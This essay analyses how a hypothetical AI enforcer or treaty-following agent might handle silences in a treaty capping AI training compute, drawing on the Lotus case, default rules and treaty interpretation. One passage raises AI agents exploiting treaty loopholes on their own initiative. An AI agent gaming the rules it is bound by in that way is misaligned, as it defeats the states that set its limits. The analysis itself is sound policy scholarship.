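# What an AI enforcer should do when a treaty is silent

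## Why treaties leave gaps, and why an AI enforcer needs a rule for them

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Every treaty has gaps, or silences, which are questions within its subject that its text does not answer. Sometimes the negotiators could not agree on an answer, and sometimes they never thought of the question. Quane (2014) points out in *Silence in International Law* that no legal system can provide for every circumstance, and that international law also lacks a clear constitution to direct what happens when no rule applies. Usually the states concerned argue until they resolve the question, or a court finds a principle that settles it.

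When a treaty is silent, people can work out what to do. Diplomats can ask for new instructions, and judges can hear both sides before they decide. If states handed enforcement to an AI system, it would meet the same gaps, but it might have to respond to a data centre that was already running when nobody was available to consult. Whatever it did would settle the question. Its designers would therefore have to choose a rule for such cases beforehand, or its response would be an accidental result of its training.

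### The compute treaty

Suppose two states, A and B, want to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. Developers train such a system, called a model, by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Outsiders may be able to estimate this number, often called compute, from the chips and electricity used. So A and B sign a treaty in which each agrees not to allow any single training run of more than 10^26 operations.

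A developer can train a finished model further, and A had wanted that training to count towards the cap. B refused. To avoid losing the treaty, the two delegations signed a text that does not mention further training. This is a deliberate gap, one the parties knew about and left because they could not agree.

The treaty also has an unforeseen gap, because nobody at the talks thought of merging models. Engineers can train several models separately and then combine them, for instance by averaging the numbers inside them, into one model with some of the abilities of each.

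The arithmetic is simple. A developer in B could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later spend another 9 × 10^25 on it, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26 with no single run above the cap. Four models of 8 × 10^25 operations each, once merged, have 3.2 × 10^26 operations behind them. (The merged model would probably be weaker than one trained in a single run of that size. The cap takes no account of that either way.)

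An ambiguous word is a different problem from a gap. Chips can do arithmetic at higher or lower precision, and low-precision operations take less computation but are not equivalent to high-precision ones. If the treaty limits "operations" without specifying the precision, its interpreter has to pick one of the word's meanings. On merging, the treaty has no wording to interpret. The jurist Lucien Siorat, whose classification Quane reports, likewise separated treaties of doubtful meaning from treaties that provide no solution at all.

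In practice, it is hard to tell an ambiguity from a gap. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, observed that one can always redescribe an ambiguity as a gap in expression. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites this point in its study of how courts complete unfinished contracts. States would have reasons to exploit this. A could insist that further training merely continues the original "training run", and so try to gain through interpretation what it failed to get in negotiations. B would answer that the treaty is silent on further training and that all the negotiators knew why.

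It also takes judgement to tell a gap from a matter the treaty was never about. The compute treaty has no rule on fishing, and nobody would call that a gap. Jörg Kammerhofer, another theorist Quane discusses, uses "gap in the law" only for matters the law *ought* to govern, and holds that we can find such gaps only by using a standard from outside the law. This is easier when a treaty states its subject, but it's still not obvious whether, say, selling chips to a third country falls within the subject of a treaty on training runs.

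### Why negotiators leave questions open

Arbel and Hoffman, building on a 1968 article by E. Allan Farnsworth, write that a contract may be silent on a point because the parties disagreed about it, because they chose to leave it for later or to a known default, or because they overlooked it. The same reasons apply well enough to treaties, even though states, unlike private parties, mostly have no court above them.

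Parties sometimes leave a treaty silent on a point because they know their interests diverge there and would rather sign without settling it. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), for example, gives a coastal state rights over the fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and gives other states freedom of navigation in the same waters. No article settles whether a foreign navy may hold exercises there. Brazil and Italy are both parties to the convention, but Brazil declared that it does not authorise such exercises without the coastal state's consent, while Italy declared that a coastal state has no right to authorise them or even to receive notice of them.

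Sometimes the parties see the question and decide an answer isn't worth writing yet, because the existing default suits them or because they trust somebody to decide well later. The Montreal Protocol (1987), which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had no procedure for dealing with a party that broke it. Article 8 left that to the parties' later meetings, which adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a lasting one in 1992. It is debatable whether such silence is a gap. Arbel and Hoffman say that parties who stay silent because they know and like the default are drafting efficiently.

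Other gaps are oversights. The United Nations Charter names the Soviet Union as a permanent member of the Security Council but has no provision for a permanent member ceasing to exist. The drafters in 1945 seem not to have considered it. In December 1991 Russia informed the Secretary-General that it was continuing the Soviet membership, and no state objected. Article 23 still lists the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics.

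Arbel and Hoffman count wild, unforeseeable events as oversight as well; their example is the container ship Ever Given, which got stuck in the Suez Canal. For treaties about technology it makes sense to separate out inventions that arrive after signature, since no amount of care would have caught them. The Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) entitles countries to a share of the benefits from their genetic resources, which it defines in terms of physical material. Cheap sequencing later allowed companies to work from a digital record of the genes, with no sample crossing a border. Countries argued for years about whether the convention reached such data, and in 2022 they agreed to build a separate mechanism for it. (Some of them thought that the existing words covered the data all along, so the trouble with telling a gap from an ambiguity turns up here too.)

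The reason for a silence affects what anyone can learn from it. Arbel and Hoffman argue that where the parties disagreed, there is no shared intention to recover, and a judge who fills the gap may be picking a side in a dispute the parties chose to avoid. Where the parties overlooked the point or left it for later, the rest of the document is still evidence of what they would have wanted, and language models were good at using that evidence in experiments with real contracts. Siorat drew a similar distinction for international courts, holding that if states intended the silence, the court must declare a *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no answer.

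Quane objects that Siorat's approach treats international law as fixed when it is always changing. States may be partway to agreeing on a rule for a point where the law looks empty. An enforcer that knew only the signed text of the compute treaty would not know if A and B had resumed talks about further training and were close to a deal.

The kinds of gap also overlap. Arbel and Hoffman note that one can always recast carelessness as a decision not to take precautions. The parties may also have foreseen different things. Suppose B's engineers thought of merging during the talks and B's delegation kept quiet. The gap is then unforeseen for A but closer to a plan for B, and the treaty's text doesn't show the difference.

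### What could pass through the gaps

This matters because evidence from December 2026 suggests that developers could still train very capable models under a cap of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's data on model training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which now get more out of each operation.

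Kaplan's data are also relevant to the argument about further training that A lost. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same score on the text-prediction measure. Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. So the gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, and a state that doesn't count later training omits a substantial source of capability. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not run all the capability tests with the same settings.

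backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures include the reinforcement learning, and worries about what they mean for international agreements that rely on compute. Most of these Claude models would therefore have been legal under both A's and B's versions of the compute treaty. The treaty's answer about a run of 9 × 10^25 operations is outdated, but it is clear, so this is not a gap. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more, and that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

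As algorithms improve, each gap allows a larger gain in capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. The estimate dates from 2024 and is probably low by now, but even at that rate the compute needed falls ninefold in two years. Two years after signature, the extra 9 × 10^25 operations that B's developer puts through the further-training gap would therefore achieve what took about 8 × 10^26 operations at signature, which is eight times the cap.

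A government acting alone can respond by lowering its compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it backed a California AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has recommended a tenth of that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower figure appears in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of regulatory proposals. Under the compute treaty, however, A cannot lower the cap unless B agrees.

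Better drafting would help, up to a point. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work a compute limit should cover so that companies can't escape the limit by relabeling what they do. The simplest definition they find counts all work by AI companies. They look for a narrower one, partly so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety, and they accept that its boundaries will be fuzzy. B would be very unlikely to sign the simple version, since it would not accept even a clause on further training.

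### Default rules

Law fills in missing terms with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree on something else. For example, if someone dies without a will, the law decides who gets the house, but people who want a different result can write a will.

Many defaults copy what most parties would have wanted, so that people don't have to write everything down. Lawyers call these majoritarian. In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described another type, the penalty default, which is deliberately unwelcome to at least one party so that this party will speak up and bargain for something else. Their best-known example is the American rule for a sale of goods with no stated quantity. A court treats the quantity as zero instead of working out a reasonable one, which gives buyers and sellers a strong reason to write down a number.

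For merged models, a majoritarian default would require working out what most states would want in such a treaty, and there are hardly any similar treaties to generalise from. A penalty default might add together the operations behind every merged model and count the total against the cap. If B was secretly planning to merge models, it would have to raise the subject during the talks to get a different rule, which would alert A to its interest in merging.

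But a penalty can only draw out what somebody knows, so it does nothing about a technique that no one has imagined. It would not draw out anything about further training either, since both sides had already said all they had to say, but it would change the bargaining. If the enforcer took silence to mean that further training counted, B would have to concede something to get an exemption. If it took silence to mean the opposite, A would have to concede something to get coverage, so both states would care which default the enforcer came with.

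### Two jobs for an AI system

The better developed of the two proposals is the treaty-following agent, an AI agent that carries out one state's instructions but refuses actions that would breach a named treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on the site of the Institute for Law & AI, extends the idea of law-following AI to treaties. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI as a plausibly desirable form of AI technology. If an official in B told a treaty-following agent to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, it would decline. This appeals to A because the machines that do B's work would be built to comply with the treaty.

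*Treaty-Following AI* claims benefits for its proposal only "if technically and legally feasible". It lists several obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, including the risk that AI agents will exploit loopholes in a treaty, whether or not their state told them to. It also considers two ways for agents to interpret their treaty. They could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the states could write special rules of interpretation and set up a body to settle disputes. Either approach could include a rule for cases where the treaty is silent.

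The parties to a treaty would jointly authorise an AI enforcer to judge compliance and act on breaches, perhaps by cutting the power to a data centre or imposing a penalty fixed in advance. This idea comes far more from informal, openly speculative writing about AI and war than from legal scholarship. It starts from an argument associated with the political scientist James Fearon, that two states sometimes fight a war both would rather avoid because neither can make a promise the other will believe. Within a country, courts and police make promises believable. Rival powers have never had an enforcer they trusted enough to do this for them, and proponents hope an AI system with verifiable rules might fill that role.

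No state is known to use an AI system in either role.

### May the state do it, and may the enforcer stop it?

Suppose B's developer starts a second round of training on a finished model. Whether the treaty lets B allow this is a separate question from whether the enforcer may act against it. People tend to confuse the two because in ordinary policing, an officer may usually intervene if something is illegal. International courts have always kept the questions further apart. A court can find that a state broke its obligations without having the power to make it stop.

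Whether B should allow further training is a separate question from whether the enforcer has authority over it. One might think B ought not to allow the training because it defeats the treaty's purpose, and still think A and B never gave a machine authority over it, which B had in fact refused to do. Ilmar Tammelo's view, as Quane describes it, is that where the law is silent it has left the matter "completely at large". B would then be free in fact to go ahead, but without permission from the treaty. A would be equally free to respond with any lawful measure of its own, such as refusing to sell B more chips, while the enforcer stayed out of it.

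For a treaty-following agent, the second question becomes whether it may refuse an order from its own state. When the official tells it to begin the further training, it either begins or doesn't, so it has no neutral course. An AI enforcer can at least abstain, although B would be quite content with that.

There are four obvious candidates for the rule. A permissive default allows whatever the treaty does not prohibit, so B may both train further and merge. International lawyers call this the Lotus principle, after a 1927 judgment. Purposive gap-filling picks the answer that best serves the treaty's aims, which for a treaty meant to slow AI development probably means counting both the further training and the merger. A prohibitive default forbids both until the parties authorise them. Finally, the enforcer could enforce only the agreed terms and, where the parties left a term open, apply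 only the version most favourable to the party it is acting against. The contract scholar Omri Ben-Shahar proposed such a rule, the pro-defendant default, for deliberately incomplete contracts.

On the question of further training, the permissive default and the pro-defendant default both leave B's data centre running. The permissive default also means that B has done nothing wrong, whereas under the pro-defendant default the enforcer takes no view on that, and A can go on saying that B has done wrong.

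## Permitting whatever the treaty does not prohibit

Lawyers call the permissive default the Lotus principle, after a French mail steamer. On 2 August 1926 the Lotus hit the Turkish coal ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight Turks. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds, and gave the captain of the Boz-Kourt a slightly heavier sentence.

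France protested that only French courts could try Demons, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. Article 15 of an existing treaty, signed at Lausanne in 1923, left questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties to "the principles of international law", but did not list those principles. During the negotiations, Turkey had proposed an amendment to let its courts try some crimes committed abroad, which the British delegate rejected. The drafting committee also dropped an earlier text that would have limited Turkish courts to crimes committed in Turkey.

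France argued that the failure of the Turkish amendment proved that the parties had refused Turkey this power. The Court replied that one could just as well infer from the failure of the other draft that they had not meant to limit Turkey at all. If B argued that the failure of A's proposal on further training proves that the parties chose to leave such training free, an enforcer could give a similar reply, because a failed proposal is weak evidence of what the parties agreed.

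France said that Turkey needed to point to a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction. Turkey said it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. The Court agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." It then looked for a rule against the prosecution, found none, and held that Turkey had broken no principle of international law.

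The twelve judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. One of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to an article of the Turkish penal code that punished foreigners for offences committed abroad against Turks.

### How far the ruling goes

People usually quote the case for the principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, a phrase that appears in Judge Loder's dissent. He used it to summarise Turkey's defence and regretted that his colleagues had accepted it, though the majority never stated it so bluntly.

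The majority's position was narrower. Directly after the sentence about restrictions, they added that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So the judgment also prohibits enforcement abroad by default. Turkey could try a French officer who had landed in Constantinople, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him. Cutting the power to a data centre in B is much more like sending the police than holding the trial. An AI enforcer acting for both states isn't a foreign government, but the same reasoning suggests that B may do whatever the treaty doesn't prohibit, while the enforcer needs a clause authorising everything it does on B's territory.

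The result didn't depend on the presumption either. The Court said it would have had to look for a prohibition from either side's starting point, because France assumed a rule limiting what states may do, and somebody had to prove that this rule existed. The case also had an ordinary link to Turkey, because the deaths happened on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose.

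Serdy (2026) separates the Lotus *principle* from the Lotus *rule*. The principle is that whatever international law does not prohibit is permitted. The rule is that, after a collision, each ship's flag state may prosecute if part of the offence happened on board that ship. One can think the case was rightly decided on the rule without having a view on the principle.

States later reversed the rule. Conventions of 1952 and 1958 and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea all provide that after a collision on the high seas only the flag state of the accused's ship, or the accused's own state, may prosecute. States that dislike a default are supposed to replace it in this way, but here it took them about a quarter of a century, and AI training runs take far less time.

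The replacement had an edge of its own, which a tribunal reached in 2020. Italian marines guarding a merchant ship, the Enrica Lexie, had shot dead two Indian fishermen whom they mistook for pirates. The law of the sea convention reserves prosecution in cases of collision or "any other incident of navigation". The tribunal held that a shooting by guards who had no part in steering the ship was not one. As Serdy tells it, India therefore had jurisdiction alongside Italy, much as Turkey once had alongside France. (India could not use it in the end, because the tribunal also found that the marines had immunity as state officials.)

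### The case for the default

A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. An enforcer that infers a duty from the treaty's silence holds the state to something the state did not accept and, in the case of further training, to something B expressly refused. The permissive default prevents this, as long as the enforcer reads the text correctly.

Governments seem to see their obligations this way. Serdy, a former government official, reckons that states are positivists "98% of the time", meaning that they recognise only the obligations they have consented to. He says the other 2% is when they are suing somebody. This is one man's impression, not a survey finding, but a state deciding whether to hand enforcement to a machine would presumably take its usual positivist view.

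According to *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* (Vöhringer, 2021), the International Court of Justice has often reasoned in the same way. In 1986 it held that international law limits a state's level of armaments only where the state has accepted a limit. Among the older cases, arms are about the closest comparison to training compute. A 1951 case concerned a treaty that was silent. Colombia was sheltering a Peruvian politician, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, in its embassy in Lima. The Court had already found that the asylum broke the applicable convention, but the convention had no rule on whether Colombia must then hand him over. The Court held that this silence "cannot be interpreted as imposing an obligation" to do so. It also said that the asylum had to end, and left the two governments to work out how.

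The United States Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a treaty in *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* (1989). A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and the victims' families sued the airline. The Warsaw Convention on air travel capped the damages. A related agreement among airlines set the cap at $75,000 and required them to print a notice of it on each ticket in ten-point type. Korean Air Lines had used eight-point type, and the families argued that it had therefore lost the cap's protection. The convention removed the cap for an airline that delivered no ticket, but had no such penalty for a ticket with a defective notice. The majority refused to add one. It quoted an 1821 opinion by Justice Joseph Story, who wrote that a court cannot supply a case that a treaty omits, because doing so would be "to make, and not to construe" the treaty.

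The majority also relied on what the convention did list. Its articles on baggage checks and cargo documents removed the cap if certain particulars were missing, so the drafters evidently knew how to impose that penalty and had not imposed it for passenger tickets. Lawyers call this an *a contrario* argument: the text provides for one case, so it excludes comparable cases that it leaves out. (Four of the nine justices agreed with the result but got there through the drafting history, because they did not think the text settled it.)

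Suppose the compute treaty provides that a run spread over several data centres counts as one run. B could argue *a contrario* that the parties knew how to add operations together and chose to do so only in that case. This is a decent argument about further training, since the delegations had discussed adding those operations too. It is much weaker for merging, which the parties couldn't have chosen to leave out because nobody had thought of it. The International Court of Justice warned in a 2016 judgment between Nicaragua and Colombia that such a reading is warranted only where it fits the rest of the text, the context and the treaty's object and purpose. An *a contrario* argument is therefore a claim about what the parties meant, whereas the permissive default gives an answer without any such claim.

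This rule suits an AI enforcer because the enforcer does not have to decide why the treaty is silent or what A and B would have agreed to. It therefore has little discretion to misuse, and B's lawyers can predict its answer by reading the treaty. When the enforcer makes a mistake, it is usually by failing to act. That may harm A badly, but A and B can still fix the problem by amending the treaty, which is easier than undoing the harm from shutting down the wrong data centre.

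### Permission by failing to find a prohibition

Logicians who study norms distinguish two kinds of permission. An action has *weak permission* under a set of rules if nobody can derive a prohibition of it from those rules. It has *strong permission* if the rules contain a norm that allows it, or if the permission follows from such a norm. If R is the set of rules, O means "it is obligatory that", P means "it is permitted that", ¬ means "not" and ⊢ means "one can derive", then for an action x:

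- weak permission: R ⊬ O¬x
- strong permission: R ⊢ Px

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the example of a set of rules on keeping animals. The rules allow people to have cats or not, and contain nothing about bobcats, so keeping a cat is strongly permitted and keeping a bobcat is only weakly permitted.

Philosophers have long disputed whether weak permission is really permission. Georg Henrik von Wright, in "The Analysis of Norms", a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), left open whether "may" is just the absence of "must not", and kept a separate symbol for "may" in case it is not. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) allows for systems in which some formula is neither required, permitted nor prohibited explicitly.

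*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) points out that a strong permission can make an exception to an existing prohibition and can stop future prohibitions from applying. A weak permission exists only because there is no opposing prohibition, and it lapses once one appears. So a clause stating that further training does not count towards the cap would be better for B than silence, even though a permissive enforcer would leave B's data centre running either way.

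A computer that finds no prohibition needs a further premise to conclude that none exists. Programmers call this premise the *closed-world assumption*, a term that Raymond Reiter introduced for databases in 1978. Under it, a program treats anything it cannot derive from its records as false. The assumption is reliable only to the extent that the records are complete. An airline's timetable lists all its flights, so if it shows no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, a traveller can safely conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route that day. But a patient's file may have no entry for allergies because nobody asked, and a doctor who concluded that the patient had none could kill the patient.

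Here is how an enforcer would handle further training on this basis:

1. The treaty prohibits any single training run of more than 10^26 operations.
2. B's developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later spends another 9 × 10^25 on it.
3. Neither run exceeds the cap and no other rule mentions further training, so the enforcer can't derive a prohibition.
4. By the closed-world assumption, the treaty does not prohibit the further training.
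5. By the Lotus principle, B may go ahead.

The enforcer would also permit the merger. None of the four original runs exceeds the cap, the merger itself takes very few operations, and no rule requires the enforcer to add the four runs together. One of these gaps is deliberate and the other unforeseen, but the five steps do not depend on that difference.

The fourth step is reasonable. The text is a complete, or nearly complete, list of what A and B promised each other in this treaty, because a promise they did not make is not part of it. This is the argument from consent again, in a programmer's terms. The fifth step is riskier, because the text does not list everything that international law requires of B.

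The enforcer also should not extend the assumption from rules to facts. Suppose that B's developer disconnects the electricity meters, and the enforcer can no longer derive that a run went over the cap. A program that treats whatever it cannot derive as false would conclude that the run stayed under the cap. The designers could permit whatever the treaty does not prohibit and still count missing evidence against whoever was supposed to supply it, but they would have to build the two rules separately.

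An example from Governatori and colleagues shows another way to get this wrong. One rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another requires entry in an emergency, and nobody has said which is stronger. Their system is cautious and derives neither the prohibition nor the duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Now suppose the compute treaty also obliged each state to retrain any model found to have a dangerous security flaw, and the retraining needed 2 × 10^26 operations. An enforcer that looked only for a prohibition it could derive would let B choose whether to retrain, although the treaty has two rules on the point rather than a gap. The enforcer should report that the rules conflict.

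Once somebody has written the rules in such a formal language, searching them takes little computation. In the system that Governatori and colleagues describe, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook, and the search always ends. International lawyers have no such stopping point for their search. In *Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus*, Kolb (2025) lists, among the principle's open questions, when one can say that international law contains no prohibition.

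### An agent with the default built in

The treaty-following agent seems to have this default already. *Treaty-Following AI* defines it as refusing an instruction only where the action would violate the treaty's terms. If an official in B tells the agent to start the further training and no term covers further training, the agent begins, even though no clause authorises the work. This is an inference from the definition, which does not include a rule for silences.

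How much the agent permits depends largely on how it decides what violates a term. If it reads the terms in light of the treaty's object and purpose, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires, it may conclude that "training run" covers further training after all. The default applies only after the agent has finished interpreting the terms, so designers could make the same agent more or less permissive by changing how far it interprets them.

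The agent checks only whether its actions comply with the designated treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves to future work how agents might follow states' other international obligations. B's agent could therefore comply perfectly with the compute treaty while breaking some other rule of international law.

### Objections to the principle

In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. The Court took this to mean whether international law prohibited the declaration, found no prohibition, and answered that the declaration did not violate international law. Judge Bruno Simma agreed with the answer but not with the reasoning. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) calls it a straightforward application of the Lotus principle and an "old, tired view of international law". Simma wrote that the Court ignored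 the degrees of non-prohibition, which run from "tolerated" through "permissible" to "desirable". An act that the law merely tolerates is "not illegal", which is not necessarily the same as legal. International law may also be deliberately silent on a matter. Simma distinguished a finding of deliberate silence, which reflects a clear understanding of the law, from a *non liquet*, in which a court cannot decide because the law is unclear.

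Simma's point fits further training well, since both delegations knew of the question and left it unresolved. If the enforcer certifies B's second run as lawful, it decides the question in B's favor, although A never conceded it.

Peters (2011), in *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?*, agrees that the law can do more than permit or prohibit, but doubts that deliberate silence helps much. Silence leaves secession allowed if one has already chosen freedom as the default, and prohibited if one has chosen the stability of existing states. She adds that states negotiate treaties behind closed doors, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a silence was deliberate. On this view, Simma has described the gap accurately, but an enforcer would still need a rule for it.

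The enforcer could meet Simma's objection fairly easily by stopping at the fourth step. It would report that it found no prohibition in the treaty, and would not add that B has a right to train. The Kosovo opinion provides a basis for this, since the Court noted that an act may break no rule without being the exercise of a right. Serdy warns that if people turn "nothing prohibits X" into "there is a right to X", they soon start to use that right as a defence when X breaks other rules. B's data centre would run whether or not the enforcer declared a right, but if it declared none, A could go on objecting without contradicting a ruling in B's favour.

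Peters also observes that the presumption of freedom belongs to states because they are sovereign. Kosovo's provisional institutions had only the powers that a Security Council resolution gave them, so the absence of a prohibition would not by itself permit them to act. An AI enforcer would be in the same position, because it would have only the powers that A and B gave it. It could not conclude that it may cut off the power just because no article forbids this.

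An Hertogen, a legal scholar on whose work Vöhringer draws, defends the Lotus judgment but thinks the popular principle misreads it. The majority described international law as serving two ends, the co-existence of independent states and the pursuit of their common aims. On Hertogen's reading, a state is free to do what co-existence allows, not everything the rules leave out. The outcome fits this reading quite well. The Court found that both Turkey and France could prosecute, because giving either country exclusive control would not have protected the interests of both.

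An enforcer that took this reading seriously would have to ask whether A and B can coexist if B trains further. That is a better question than whether some clause mentions further training, but it concerns strategy and intentions. A and B would give opposite answers and would be unlikely to let a machine decide between them.

In *The emptiness at the heart of international law*, Hulsroj (2024) goes further and calls the principle empty. He argues that the creators of the Permanent Court intended judges to balance the parties' interests equitably when they could find no specific rule, and that the International Court of Justice could restore this fallback through an advisory opinion. The Lotus case does show that a presumption of freedom can't settle which state should prevail when their freedoms conflict, since Turkey's freedom to prosecute came at the expense of France's claim to sole authority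 over its officer.

The compute treaty avoids the most serious form of this problem. If B trains further, A is still legally free to train more itself or to restrict trade, so the enforcer need not rank two legal claims. A may be less safe, but that is a different complaint. Equitable balancing also requires a judge whom both sides trust. Hulsroj has the International Court of Justice in mind, but A and B would have only the enforcer, and one reason for choosing the permissive default was to keep the enforcer from making such judgments.

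Vöhringer concedes to critics of the Lotus principle that international law no longer rests only on the will of each state, but argues that the principle can survive without that theory. It survives as a presumption about the order of argument, under which a state's conduct counts as lawful until somebody shows a prohibition. That prohibition could come from a treaty, a custom, a Security Council resolution or even a moral principle. If states instead needed authorisation for everything, they couldn't respond to an unexpected pandemic until a rule allowing them to act had formed.

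The pandemic argument is good for international law in general but weaker for a treaty on one dangerous activity, where the unexpected development may itself be the danger. Vöhringer argues that requiring authorisation in some field is logically the same as prohibiting unauthorised conduct there, and so is consistent with Lotus. That seems right, and it means A and B could agree to ban all training except the kinds they list, and a permissive enforcer would apply the ban as written. But a presumption compatible with so much decides little, and Vöhringer anticipates the complaint that hardly anything of the 1927 doctrine is left.

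### Duties that come from outside the treaty

Even if the compute treaty clearly does not prohibit something, B's other obligations still apply. States have duties under customary international law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law and can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it. The preamble to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties affirms that custom continues to govern questions the convention does not regulate, and the same is true of treaties generally unless the parties validly agree otherwise. Some rules, such as the prohibition of torture, bind states even if they sign a treaty to the contrary.

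Suppose B merges its four models and uses the merged model to disable A's power grid. The compute treaty has no article on how a state may use its models, so an enforcer that searches only the treaty will find no prohibition. But customary law prohibits one state from coercively intervening in another's affairs, and an attack with sufficiently grave effects may also count as a use of force. B would therefore have acted unlawfully despite the treaty's silence.

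The enforcer could search custom as well, but it would then no longer have a closed world, because no complete list of customary rules exists and states disagree about many of the proposed ones. It would also need authority to act on what it found. A and B appointed it to enforce a cap on training runs, and if it punished breaches of customary law, it would be using a power neither had given it. It would have to confine its report on the power grid to the treaty, and A would have to respond to the attack by the means states already have.

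## Filling the gap from the treaty's purpose

Under the permissive default, B can put as much computation into a model as it likes without breaking the compute treaty. One run of 9 × 10^25 operations and eleven further training rounds of the same size total about 1.1 × 10^27 operations. That is eleven times the cap, and the enforcer would find no breach at any point. Purposive gap-filling is supposed to prevent this by having the enforcer ask what the treaty is for.

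Negotiators can't list every technique that engineers will invent, and each extra clause takes time and strains goodwill, but they can usually agree on what they want to achieve. If a question comes up that nobody discussed, this shared aim is better evidence of what they would have wanted than the treaty's silence. Literal enforcement also encourages states to look for omissions, because a state may gain more from finding one than from complying. AI agents could search for them continuously and faster than lawyers can.

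Reading a treaty literally can also produce results that hardly anyone would defend. The Genocide Convention (1948) obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, but no sentence in it forbids a state to commit genocide. When Bosnia sued Serbia, the International Court of Justice could apply only that convention, so it could not rely on the ban on genocide in customary law. The Court held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide implies a duty not to commit it. Otherwise the convention would require a state to restrain a militia it had influence over, but would let it commit genocide with its own army.

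### How the Vienna Convention treats a silence

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the general rules of interpretation, and neither mentions silence. Article 31 requires the interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. A silence has no ordinary meaning, so an enforcer has to start from the words around it. The context includes the preamble, any annexes, and any related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty.

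The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal used this method on the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the two countries. The United States had promised to end lawsuits against Iran in its courts, but the text set no deadline. Iran said that the duty applied at once. The tribunal relied on the settlement's purpose and decided that good faith required the United States to act within a reasonable time. To work out how long that was, it looked at a companion declaration signed on the same day, which gave the two governments six to nine months to promote settlements of the same claims.

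Good faith also includes the *principle of effectiveness*. Under its strong version, the interpreter gives the treaty as much effect as possible. Under its weak version, the interpreter only avoids readings that leave a provision without effect, and chooses a workable reading over an unworkable one if the text allows both. The convention adopted the weak version. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the draft rules for the United Nations' International Law Commission, had proposed a separate article on effectiveness, partly to govern when an interpreter may add unstated terms. The Commission dropped the article, which some members worried would permit the strong version. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the American delegate Myres McDougal proposed a much more open method that did not give the text priority, and the other states decisively rejected it.

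The weak version is still useful. Suppose B's developer stops a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, waits an hour, resumes from the saved model, and calls this a second run. If a pause were enough to start a new run, developers could keep every run under the cap by pausing, and the article would have no effect. An enforcer can reject that reading without a broader theory of the treaty's purpose.

Next, Article 31 requires the enforcer to take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that shows they agree. With only two parties, an objection from B is enough to defeat a claim of agreed practice. (A state that knows the enforcer studies its practice also has a reason to stage some.)

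The enforcer must also consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties, which lawyers call *systemic integration*. In *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), a prisoner wanted to consult a lawyer about suing a guard for defamation, and the prison refused. The European Convention on Human Rights guaranteed him a fair hearing in civil cases, but was silent on whether he could bring a case at all. The European Court of Human Rights held that the guarantee included access to a court. It relied mainly on the convention's wording, supported by the general principle that people must be able to take a civil claim to a judge.

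If A and B had both joined a wider convention that adds further training to a model's reported total, systemic integration would give A a real argument. But systemic integration doesn't let the enforcer copy outside rules into the treaty. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine argued that the Genocide Convention itself prohibits using force on the pretext of preventing genocide. The International Court of Justice replied in 2024 that international law limits what states may do to prevent genocide, but that those limits come from other rules that the convention does not incorporate.

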